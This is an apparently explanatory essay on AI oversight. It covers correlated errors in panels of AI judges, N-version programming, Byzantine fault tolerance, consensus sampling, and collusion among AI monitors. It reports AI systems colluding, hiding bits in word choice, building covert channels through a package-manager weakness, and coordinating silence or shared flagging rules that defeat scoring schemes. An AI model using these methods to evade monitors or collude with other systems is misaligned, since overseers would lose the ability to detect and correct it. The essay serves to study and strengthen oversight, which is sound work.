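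In the blind-spot example, the correlation between any two monitors is about 0.47, so the formula gives an effective number of about 1.7 independent monitors. That many independent monitors would all miss 2% of cases (0.1 to the power 1.7), but the five all miss 5%. The formula uses only the average correlation between pairs, which doesn't determine how often the whole group fails together.

### How many votes a panel of AI judges is worth

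*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for nine AI models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

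The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli also simulated judges with the same error rates but independent errors, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%. This matters for oversight because people are most likely to stop checking when every monitor agrees that nothing is wrong.

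Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy closed less than 1% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. No stable voting method closed more than 11% of the gap on any of the datasets.

Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem either. Two models from the same developer made errors that were only slightly more similar than those of two models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs each had models from two developers. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.93.

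On two more sets of language questions and a test of choosing the better of two AI responses, the effective number was between 2.0 and 2.5. The best single judge beat the panel on all three, by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, but identifying that judge requires an answer key. In the main test, the panel still did better than a judge picked at random, which on average was right only about 68% of the time.

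The sentence pairs were also ambiguous, and people often disagreed about them, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

These were all classification or preference tasks, and nobody was trying to fool the judges. Errors could be more similar or less similar among monitors that read agent logs, so the figure of two can't be assumed for AI oversight in general. The study does show that using models from different brands is poor evidence that their errors are independent.

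In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement in September with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On the three collections of language questions that Kohli used, the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 independent judges. Putting these figures back into the formula gives average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, higher than Kohli's 0.33 to 0.39 on the same collections.

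Li and colleagues also show that the effective number depends on what the panel is for. If the aim is to estimate how people's opinions divide on a question, say 60% to 40%, instead of finding one correct answer, the 32 judges do as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. By a measure of how varied the judges' deviations from human opinion are, they match 4.2 to 6.5 people. The count based on right and wrong answers is the lowest, and it seems the most relevant for catching deception.

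More judges would add little. For estimating opinion, the researchers calculate that going from 32 to 64 similar judges would add the equivalent of at most 0.12 of a person.

Choosing the members differently helped more. Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five and of seven with the panel of the most accurate individual models. In every case, they could improve both accuracy and variety by replacing at most two members. The replacements that increased variety most removed models ranked in the top six for accuracy and added models ranked fifteenth or lower. The accuracy gains were small, between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, and might shrink on new questions because the researchers measured them on the same questions they had used to choose the panels.

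### Judges that resemble the model they judge

Monitors can also share blind spots with the AI they watch. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes they do.

Because any two accurate models agree often, the researchers use a measure that allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

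where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each possible answer.

Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's real accuracy and its similarity to the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

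After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Barring models from judging their own work is therefore not enough, because a different model with the same misconceptions will accept the same wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their models date from early 2025 or before, but the higher correlations among the 32 newer judges fit the same trend. The comparison is rough because the two panels differ in size and membership as well as age. If the trend is real, replacing every monitor with the best available model could make each one more accurate but their mistakes less independent.

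### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Long before AI judges existed, software engineers argued about whether separately written programs would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Its supporters expected the teams to make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985; journal version 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch a missile, all from the same specification. The researchers ran every version on a million realistic inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than independence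 would predict.

The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and six never failed. Groups of three, voting by majority, failed on 0.004% on average. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of about 17. With independent failures, the average group would have failed on only about 0.00015% of inputs, because two of its three members would have had to fail at once:

$$3 \times 0.0007^2 \approx 0.0000015.$$

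So the vote was well worth having, but the groups failed more than 20 times as often as the multiplication predicts. The gap matters most to someone who needs an extremely low failure rate and has estimated it by multiplying.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three former students objected. They said the students who wrote the programs had worked casually, the acceptance test of 200 inputs was too small, and the task was too simple to allow much variety. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had given different results.

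Knight and Leveson answered these points about five years after the first paper, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The 200 inputs were used only to check that a program was fit to enter the experiment, and the students had also tested their own work. The longer specification in the main UCLA experiment told programmers which algorithms to use, which would reduce variety among the programs. Most importantly, they found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. The team had counted identical faults in the code, but a vote fails when several programs go wrong on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical.

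Many of the simultaneous failures came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. The programmers had made different mistakes handling the same difficult inputs. All the correlated failures involved versions from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart.

I think the reply is right on this central point. The critics' process might well produce better programs, but that doesn't show that the remaining failures would be independent. A NASA-led group, which included the critic John Kelly, later tested 20 versions developed with a method close to the one the critics preferred. It also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

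Knight and Leveson say that their result might not extend to other programs and that they never told anyone not to use N-version programming. They object to relying on it for extremely low failure rates when those rates are calculated by assuming that the versions fail independently.

The critics also complained about the definition of failure. If three programs give three different wrong answers, the vote has no winner, so the system doesn't output a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson reply that by this standard, any program could be perfectly reliable if it stopped every time it ran. Whether giving no answer counts as a failure depends on the job, since a flight computer has to keep working but an AI assistant can often decline to answer.

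### Byzantine fault tolerance

Computer scientists have a precise theory of how machines can agree when some of them may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different machines. They call such faults *Byzantine*, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan when some may be traitors.

Three generals can't cope with even one traitor. Suppose the commander orders Ann to attack, but Bob tells her that the commander ordered him to retreat. Either the commander has sent conflicting orders or Bob is lying. Ann receives the same messages in both cases, so she can't tell which.

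With a fourth general, she can take the majority of what she hears. In general, $n$ machines can tolerate $f$ arbitrary faults only if

$$n \ge 3f + 1.$$

(This is the standard case. Fewer machines can be enough if they sign their messages and the messages arrive on time.)

A typical protocol with $3f+1$ machines accepts a decision once $2f+1$ of them support it. Any two groups of that size have at least

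$$2(2f+1) - (3f+1) = f+1$$

members in common. At most $f$ machines are faulty, so at least one of the shared members is honest, and an honest machine won't support two conflicting decisions. With four machines, for example, any two groups of three have at least two members in common.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose applying this to AI. Several models would receive the same input, each would suggest an action, and the system would act only when enough of them agreed. They recommend models with different designs, training data and suppliers. Tolerating a single faulty model would take four models, and therefore about four times the computing power.

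This would protect against some dangers. If an attacker took over one of the four models, that model could not issue a command by itself or persuade the others that they had agreed to different things. But the protocol guarantees only that the honest models reach the same decision, which could still be wrong.

In a bank's database, agreement is usually enough, because working computers that run the same program on the same records get the same balance. But honest AI models can disagree, and a model can follow the protocol and still be wrong about the question. For the vote to give the right answer, models that are merely mistaken must also count toward the limit of $f$ faulty models.

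Suppose each model is mistaken on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, more than one of four models is mistaken on 5.2% of inputs, and more than four of thirteen are mistaken on only 0.6%. If the models share a blind spot that covers 5% of inputs, as in the first example, these figures become 6.5% and 5.0%, so adding nine models barely improves the result.

deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge this. They write that the guarantee is void if one flaw affects more than $f$ models, and that models with a common bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision." They therefore see consensus as an addition to alignment work, not a replacement for it. Their remedy is diversity, and they point to the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth with independently written software as a backup. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that independent authorship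 helps, but can't justify assuming independence.

Voting can also overrule a correct alarm. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object in the road as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the vote keeps the car moving. They present this as a success because the fifth module is mistaken, but if it were the only one to detect a real person, the same rule would cause an accident. They discuss this trade-off later and suggest stricter rules for sensitive actions. In oversight, a lone alarm may be the most valuable evidence available, so it should at least lead to further review.

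### Consensus sampling

The consensus sampling method of Kalai and colleagues offers a guarantee that doesn't require anyone to recognise a bad output. It needs $k$ models, each able to write an answer and calculate its own probability of writing any given answer. The operator assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, but doesn't need to know which ones.

For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

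1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write a candidate answer $y$.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models would give to $y$.
3. Accept $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If the candidate is rejected, start again. After $R$ rejections, give no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. The unsafe one writes a program with a hidden weakness and gives that exact program a probability of 20%, while each safe model gives it one in a billion. The average of the two smallest numbers is one in a billion and the average of all three is about 6.7%, so the algorithm accepts the program with a probability of about 1.5 in 100 million. If all three models gave it 20%, the algorithm would accept it every time.

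The proof of the risk bound is short. In any one round, the chance of choosing $y$ as the candidate is the average of all $k$ probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the chance of both choosing and accepting $y$ is simply the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. This can't be more than the average probability that any $s$ safe models give to $y$. Adding up over all unsafe answers and over $R$ rounds gives

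$$\text{risk} \le R \times \text{average risk of the safest } s \text{ models}.$$

If the safe models each have a one in a billion chance of giving an unsafe answer and $R$ is 100, the risk is at most one in ten million per prompt. This holds for every definition of "unsafe", including kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. But the bound adds up over prompts, so the guarantee allows a total risk of up to 10% over a million prompts.

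The guarantee depends on the safe models, so it does not help if every model gives unsafe answers, or if the supposedly safe ones share a fault that makes the same unsafe answer likely. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around safety training and often work on many models at once.

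It also does little about messages that safe models could easily produce by accident. If the AI that hides one bit in its choice between "Hi" and "Hello" is grouped with two honest models that choose at random, the accepted greeting carries the intended bit two times in three, just as it would if the operator picked one of the three models at random for each reply. An accomplice could still recover a message that the AI repeated over many replies.

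The operator also has to calculate the probabilities by running the models, rather than take them from the models' answers. If the unsafe model in the earlier example could write its flawed program while giving zero as its probability of doing so, the algorithm would accept the program three times in four.

The main practical difficulty is *overlap*. Safe models need to give reasonable probabilities to some of the same answers, or the algorithm will rarely accept anything. For a set $S$ of safe models, Kalai and colleagues define the overlap as

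$$\Delta(S) = \sum_y \min_{i \in S} p_i(y),$$

where $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to $y$. It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never give the same answer. When a majority of the models are safe, the chance of getting no answer is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\Delta(S)}{s}\right)^R.$$

With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, this is $0.9^R$, which is less than one in 30,000 for $R = 100$. But two good models might explain the same idea in completely different words, and for long texts the overlap can be so small that the algorithm almost never answers. Yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas are more promising, because there are fewer ways to write the same answer.

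In a small test with images, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling returned none of these pictures across 30 prompts. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts when $R$ was 1 and answered all of them when $R$ was 4. The two honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. Zero in 30 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 12% for returning the altered pictures.

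In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) criticise the method for refusing too often and for coping badly when unsafe models work together. In their simulations, it gave no answer 72 to 83% of the time. Their own version always answers, because after $R$ rejections it returns one of the rejected candidates.

They report that 83% of their version's answers came from safe models, compared with 20% for the original. When the unsafe models colluded, the figures were 68% and 1.5%. These figures count every refusal against the original. Among the answers the original did give, about 72% came from safe models without collusion and about 9% with it. The 9% does not contradict the theorem, which limits how often an answer is unsafe, not how often it comes from an unsafe model. An unsafe model can write a harmless answer, and the acceptance rule is meant to let such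 answers through.

The new version also has a weaker guarantee than Cui and colleagues suggest. Their bound has an extra term for the risk of returning a rejected candidate, and they treat this term as negligible because it shrinks quickly as $R$ grows. But the term contains the probability that the original algorithm would have refused, which was at least 72% in their simulations. So the extra risk is small only when the original would seldom have refused.

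Refusing too often is still a serious fault in a system people want to use. An operator could pass the refused questions to a person, but at a refusal rate of 72%, that person would answer most of the questions the system receives.

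## Whether monitors will report what they see

A monitor that recognises deception may not report it. Several of Martin's auditors caught him cheating and kept quiet, because each had padded a mileage claim and suspected that he knew. Their silence was deliberate, unlike a shared mistake. *Collusion* means cooperation among AI systems against their overseer's purpose. It can involve secret messages but doesn't have to, and the auditors never discussed Martin.

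### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

In 2022 Eric Drexler took on a common belief among AI safety researchers, that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one. If the belief is right, nobody can use such systems to check each other. Drexler wanted to do exactly that, with some systems proposing answers to questions and others looking for faults in them. He listed conditions that make collusion easier, and their opposites:

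| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to join in | Many systems have to join in |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | A single defector ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They act repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each acts once and sees little |
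| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation |

Engineers have other reasons to want most of the right-hand column. For example, varied proposers and critics improve the answers, and a fixed model with no memory of earlier questions gives more stable results. Overseers of software also have options that employers of people lack. They can deny the systems a shared clock, which makes it harder to time a joint action. They can restart a copy from a saved state and try it in many different situations, so a lie would have to hold up in all of them.

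Drexler pointed out that "collusion is inevitable" is a claim about every possible arrangement, so a single workable arrangement refutes it, even if others would fail. The logic is sound, but Drexler offered only conditions for a workable design, not a built and tested one. One commenter objected that people choosing what to work on need to know which approaches will probably succeed, and Drexler agreed that this mattered too.

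Drexler also quoted Paul Christiano's 2015 complaint that the case for robust collusion rested on many unstated assumptions. Seven years later, Drexler had still not seen anyone state them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky responded with what he called the standard argument. If twenty systems are much smarter than you, and would all do better if they all cooperated than if they all betrayed each other, he argued, it takes a certain hubris to think you could make them betray each other. They could cooperate without anyone arranging it, because each could simulate the kinds of systems the others might be, estimate how likely they were to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough.

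Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to prove this formally. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences includes one that would betray the rest, but thought the question was which systems people can produce with current training methods. He could also believe that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but he asked how anyone would use them to stop stronger systems, built six months later, from destroying the world.

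Drexler answered that systems with focused abilities could be excellent at engineering design, planning and testing defences, and that people could use them to build strong physical defences before the more dangerous systems arrived. By this point both accepted that some useful systems might not collude, so the argument was mainly about whether those systems would be strong enough to matter.

Yudkowsky also objected that AIs have to think about other minds and about deception to spy on each other. He would rather build a system that never thinks about either, with an alarm that goes off if it starts.

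### Copies of one model

Another commenter doubted that copies of the same model would ever betray each other. A small example shows why they might not. Two monitors have seen the same deception, and each can report it or stay silent. The payoffs are as follows, with the first monitor's first:

| | Second reports | Second stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| First reports | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| First stays silent | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

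A monitor that takes the other's choice as given will report, because reporting yields 5 rather than 3 if the other stays silent, and 1 rather than 0 if the other reports. But two copies in the same position may each reason that the other will make the same choice. Each then compares 3 for joint silence with 1 for joint reporting, and stays silent. The reward of 5 for reporting alone doesn't affect the decision. To get such copies to report, the overseer has to make joint reporting worth more than joint silence.

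Drexler accepted that copies of a model need special care because they will always give the same deceptive answer to the same question, so he would often count them as one source of information. Limits on communication would still prevent any plan that needed new shared knowledge. He added that most of the roles he had in mind, such as proposer and critic, call for systems that are not copies. He also noted that anyone who hopes to rely on one aligned model would be relying on a system made up entirely of copies.

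### MIRI's position today

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, still rejects the idea. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, it predicts that AIs smart enough to matter will probably collude. It compares the plan to a city of quarrelling sociopaths ruled by a few children. The children pay informers from a treasure chest, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

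MIRI also sees a dilemma in choosing the monitors. They have to be clever enough to understand every trick the other AIs might use, but not so capable that they might betray people themselves. If humans use misaligned AIs to build an aligned superintelligence, MIRI expects those AIs to have the strongest incentive to cooperate with each other just before the work is finished, because finishing it would end their last chance of taking control.

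The dilemma is a serious problem for schemes whose monitors are general-purpose AIs, but less of one for simple tools such as probes, which have no goals. The rest of the case describes a motive for collusion. It does not show, as Christiano and Drexler had asked, that systems with different aims would manage to agree on a plan and trust each other to carry it out.

### Which conditions survive

Much depends on how many of Drexler's conditions still hold for general-purpose systems with similar training.

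As with missed deceptions, adding monitors helps only if they decide independently. Twenty copies that always make the same decision are no more likely to report than one. Diverse monitors are getting harder to find because developers train their models on much of the same text, and models from different companies already make similar mistakes. That text also includes a great deal about how people monitor AI, so the models can probably recognize their situation.

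Limits on communication can fail too. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from each other. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that the agents built their own channels by exploiting a weakness in a package manager, a program that installs other software. Agents that work for days with a memory also fail Drexler's fifth condition, because they act repeatedly and can watch each other.

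The condition that one defector ruins the conspiracy is the easiest to preserve, because it depends on rules the overseer sets. In a majority vote, colluding monitors can outvote an honest one. If every alarm leads to a review, one honest monitor is enough to trigger one, though the overseer has to review more false alarms.

Drexler's case is therefore strongest for the systems he described, which answer separate questions and remember nothing between them. It is much weaker for long-running agents built on similar models. Nobody has shown that these agents must collude, but a designer who claims they won't needs evidence about the particular system.

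### Paying monitors to agree

Incentives might help get monitors to report what they see. For an AI, a "payment" could be a reward during training, or the extra memory and processing power that David Brin suggests. The economic models below assume that a monitor values its payment and acts to increase it. Testers would have to find out whether a given AI does this.

When nobody knows the right answer, an obvious method is to reward monitors for agreeing with each other. The Multi-Box Protocol does this by raising a system's reputation when it matches the majority. Suppose two monitors each judge a log correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of logs if both report honestly, but on 100% if both always report "all clear" without reading anything, so this method gives the largest reward to monitors that miss every deceptive log.

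Peer prediction, the family of methods that Qiu and colleagues use for questions nobody can mark, tries to correct this. A simple version subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. The overseer measures how often the two monitors' reports match on the same log, and then how often one monitor's report on a log matches the other's report on a *different* log. The score is the difference:

$$\text{score} = \Pr(\text{match on the same log}) - \Pr(\text{match on different logs}).$$

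Honest monitors each flag 18% of logs, so their reports on different logs match with probability $0.18^2 + 0.82^2 \approx 0.70$. Monitors that always report "all clear" match every time, whether they review the same log or different ones, so they score zero.

| What both monitors do | Match, same log | Match, different logs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Always report "all clear" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
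| Flag logs whose number ends in 00 to 17 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A monitor that switches to "all clear" alone also scores nothing, so honesty is an equilibrium. But the monitors in the last row score more than twice as much as honest ones while flagging the same share of logs, so an overseer who only counts alarms won't notice the difference. These monitors need a common rule, which they could agree on in a message or might each learn from similar training.

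A related difficulty arises when deception is rare. *Robust relational contracts* (2024) studies an employer and a worker who both report on the worker's performance. If truthful reporting depends on penalties for mismatched reports, the worker must sometimes shirk. Otherwise, both sides could always report "good work" without looking. Likewise, if an AI almost never deceives anyone, two monitors can agree nearly always by reporting "no deception" without reading the logs.

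### A supervisor who can be bought

Collusion between a monitor and the system it watches is a separate problem. Tirole analysed it for human organisations in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986), using a model with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In one example, the agent is a worker who makes parts, and the supervisor is an engineer who checks a sample for faults. The principal sees only that the parts arrive.

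If the principal can observe every payment, paying the engineer a fixed wage solves the problem. The engineer then has no reason to lie, so the principal can base the worker's pay on the engineer's reports.

Now suppose the worker can secretly pay the engineer, and a clean report is worth 100 to the worker. An engineer who finds faults can hide them in return for 50, which leaves both better off. A bounty of 120 for reporting faults doesn't help the principal, because the pair then gains 20 overall whenever the engineer reports some, so the worker can make faulty parts on purpose and share the bounty. In general, the two will choose whatever brings them the most money together. Tirole concludes that in this example the supervisor is "completely useless", and the principal would not hire one.

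He says this is an extreme case. If the principal can later observe something related to the quality of the parts, such as customer complaints, the supervisor's pay can depend on it and the reports become useful again. For AI oversight, this is a reason to check some of the monitors' reports against evidence that neither they nor the monitored system controls.

Tirole expects that the secret payment usually won't be money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of French state organisations, in which foremen tended to side with their workers and told managers little. Two AIs that review each other's work could each stay silent in return for the other's silence. Long relationships make such bargains easier to enforce, and Tirole gives this as a reason to move civil servants between posts and to use outside consultants. An overseer could rotate AI monitors and erase their memories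 between jobs. This would prevent them from returning favours, but copies that expect each other to make the same choice could still collude without remembering any.

A monitored system can also threaten the monitor. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study an agent who can retaliate against a monitor for reporting. If the principal investigates only after a report, an agent who is investigated knows that the monitor reported. Responding strongly to each report is the better policy when monitors are certain to report truthfully, but it makes retaliation easier when they can choose to stay silent. If the principal also investigates at random, the agent can't be sure that a report prompted the investigation, which gives the monitor some protection.

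Adding a second monitor to watch the first raises the same problem with the second. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain of guardians who have no ethical motives, each watching the next. Any two neighbours can make a corrupt bargain to avoid a punishment that would leave the pair worse off overall. Strulovici finds that this makes monitoring impossible, however long the chain, unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. Otherwise, someone in the chain has to be trustworthy for reasons other than payment, or something has to stop neighbours from bargaining.

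### Planted violations

Even an honest monitor may not bother to look. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, working paper 2010, journal article 2012) illustrates this with a restaurant. The owner, Ann, hires Bob to count the till each night and report whether the money matches the bills. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he can report that result every night without counting.

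Rahman's solution is for Ann to take money from the till herself on some nights, without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob now has to count the money to know what to say. Airport security agencies do something similar when they superimpose images of bombs on the screens of baggage scanners.

Rahman also works out the payments. A monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday. Monitoring costs Robinson 1, and if he doesn't monitor he learns nothing. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability $\mu$ and to shirk otherwise. She pays Robinson

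$$\frac{1}{\mu} \text{ for a correct "worked"}, \qquad \frac{1}{1-\mu} \text{ for a correct "shirked"}.$$

If Friday shirks on instruction 1% of the time, Robinson is paid about 1.01 for correctly reporting work and 100 for correctly reporting shirking. If he always answers "worked" without monitoring, he earns 1 on average. If he monitors, he earns 2 on average but bears a cost of 1, so he does equally well either way. Raising both payments in the same proportion makes monitoring strictly better. The rarer the planted violations, the more Robinson must be paid for catching one.

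The general result, Theorem 4 in the working paper, is easy to misstate. It concerns the behaviour the owner wants, such as Friday working. Call a participant's deviation *detectable* if it changes the probability of some report in at least one situation the owner could arrange. In symbols, if $\sigma$ is the deviation, then

$$\Pr(s \mid a, \sigma) \ne \Pr(s \mid a)$$

for some set of reports $s$ and some combination of instructions $a$. The theorem says that the owner can get as close as she likes to the wanted behaviour, whatever the participants' preferences, if and only if every deviation from that behaviour is detectable.

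The theorem does not require that the monitor's deviations from monitoring also be detectable. If Robinson has a shortcut that produces exactly the same reports as proper monitoring in every situation, nobody can detect that he uses it, but nobody needs to, because it catches Friday just as often. If Robinson instead rests and always answers "worked", his report is wrong when Friday shirks on instruction, so the owner can detect and discourage this.

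The "only if" half of the theorem implies that if a worker can deviate in a way that never changes the reports, some preferences will make that deviation attractive, and no payment scheme can prevent it. Incentives can get a monitor to look and to report what it finds, but they can't make a deviation leave evidence. Anyone who claims that oversight is manipulation-proof because monitors have every incentive to expose deception is therefore assuming that the monitors can detect it.

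Rahman's own theorem gives a conditional guarantee, but it isn't circular, because anyone with a finite list of actions and their probabilities can check whether deviations are detectable. Like the engineers' tests for fault diagnosis, this check requires a model of the system, and nobody has such a model of an advanced AI.

The scheme may also require extremely large payments. Friday could tell Robinson what the owner had asked Friday to do, and then neither would have to make any effort. Rahman shows how to change the payments so that Friday has no reason to tell the truth about his instructions, but says it is impossible to stop Robinson from buying the information. Adding a second worker makes collusion-proof payments possible. Another limit is that an AI that could distinguish planted violations from real ones could report only the planted ones.

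### What AI agents do in markets

Experiments show that AI systems can reach collusive outcomes without anyone telling them to. Markets are convenient for studying this because economists can calculate what competition would produce.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, review the earlier work. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that simple pricing programs, each learning separately by trial and error, could settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. Lin and colleagues (2024) gave language models the job of running two rival firms. Each firm decided how much of two goods to produce, and each could make one of the goods more cheaply. The models could not exchange messages, but they could see past prices and quantities and keep notes. In all ten runs of the main setting, the firms divided the market, and each took over the good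 it made more cheaply. (Some results of this kind may come from programs that explore too little, and not from real coordination.)

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the market-division experiment with newer models and tested two remedies. One was a rule in the models' instructions that banned collusion. The other was a program that watched the public market data and issued warnings, fines and suspensions under rules the firms could see. The researchers ran each version 90 times and rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' specialisation and market shares exceeded the competitive level.

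| Version | Runs with severe collusion | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Enforced sanctions | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with it than without it. Using models from two developers didn't help either, so following Drexler's advice to diversify takes more than that. Without rules, the three mixed pairs had an average rating of 3.2, compared with 3.0 for the three pairs in which both firms ran the same model.

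The researchers explain the effect of the sanctions with a simple condition. Let $\Delta\pi$ be what a firm gains from colluding, $p$ the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and $S$ the cost of that sanction. Colluding doesn't pay if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

If the detector catches one case in five, the sanction has to be five times as large as the gain. This is also a way to read MIRI's warning. An AI that expects a successful conspiracy to give it control of the future has an enormous $\Delta\pi$, and people may have no sanction large enough to match it.

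The drop from 50% to 5.6% is impressive, but it comes from a favourable setting. All the evidence was public, and the monitor was a program with nothing to gain from the firms' profits. The rating also used only specialisation and market concentration, two of the four signals the program watched, so firms could have lowered their rating by switching to another kind of collusion without competing any harder. Total profits fell by about 16%, which suggests a real change, although the fines account for part of it. In 81 of the 90 runs, there was at least one warning or sanction, so the threat of sanctions did not deter most firms from the start.

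### Agents that review each other

The firms colluded against their customers, but for oversight it matters more whether AI monitors protect the systems they review. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues that observed collusion among agents reviewing each other's work. FAR.AI's model was similarly lenient when it approved a copy of itself, as were METR's reviewing agents when they sided with the attackers.

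Such leniency is not always collusion. FAR.AI's researchers built their model to misbehave, and METR's reviewers may have accepted the attackers' account. The overseer gets no report whatever the cause, but the remedies differ. A better reward for reporting might change the behaviour of a monitor that recognises the deception and hides it, though it would not help one that sees no problem.

### Detecting collusion from the inside

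Overseers who want to know whether monitors are colluding may learn little from the agents' conversation. In one experiment that Rose and colleagues analysed, the agents colluded without being told to, and they mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

Rose and colleagues therefore looked at the models' internal activity. They trained probes on simulated committees in which some members had instructions to collude, then combined the probes' scores across each group, for instance by checking whether a few members stood apart. They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

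The hardest test was a game of blackjack in which one agent counts the cards and tells a partner when to bet more. The two agents invent a code beforehand and hide it in ordinary table talk. The best way of combining the probes' scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 or more on each of four open-weight models, although the probes had not been trained on the game. A monitor that read the conversation did far worse. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when told to look for suspicious behaviour, flagged every game, whether or not the agents were colluding.

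These figures describe the best method for each model, and no method was best for every model. An operator would have to choose one before knowing which would work. Rose and colleagues expect this problem to remain because the best test probably depends on how many agents are colluding and how strong the signal is, and a monitor doesn't have that information.

The origin of the collusion also matters. Collusion can be *instructed*, when someone tells the agents to do it; *trained*, when the developer's training produces it, deliberately or by accident; or *spontaneous*, when agents find it useful and nobody asked for it. Rose and colleagues trained their probes on instructed collusion and found that the probes only partly carried over to spontaneous collusion.

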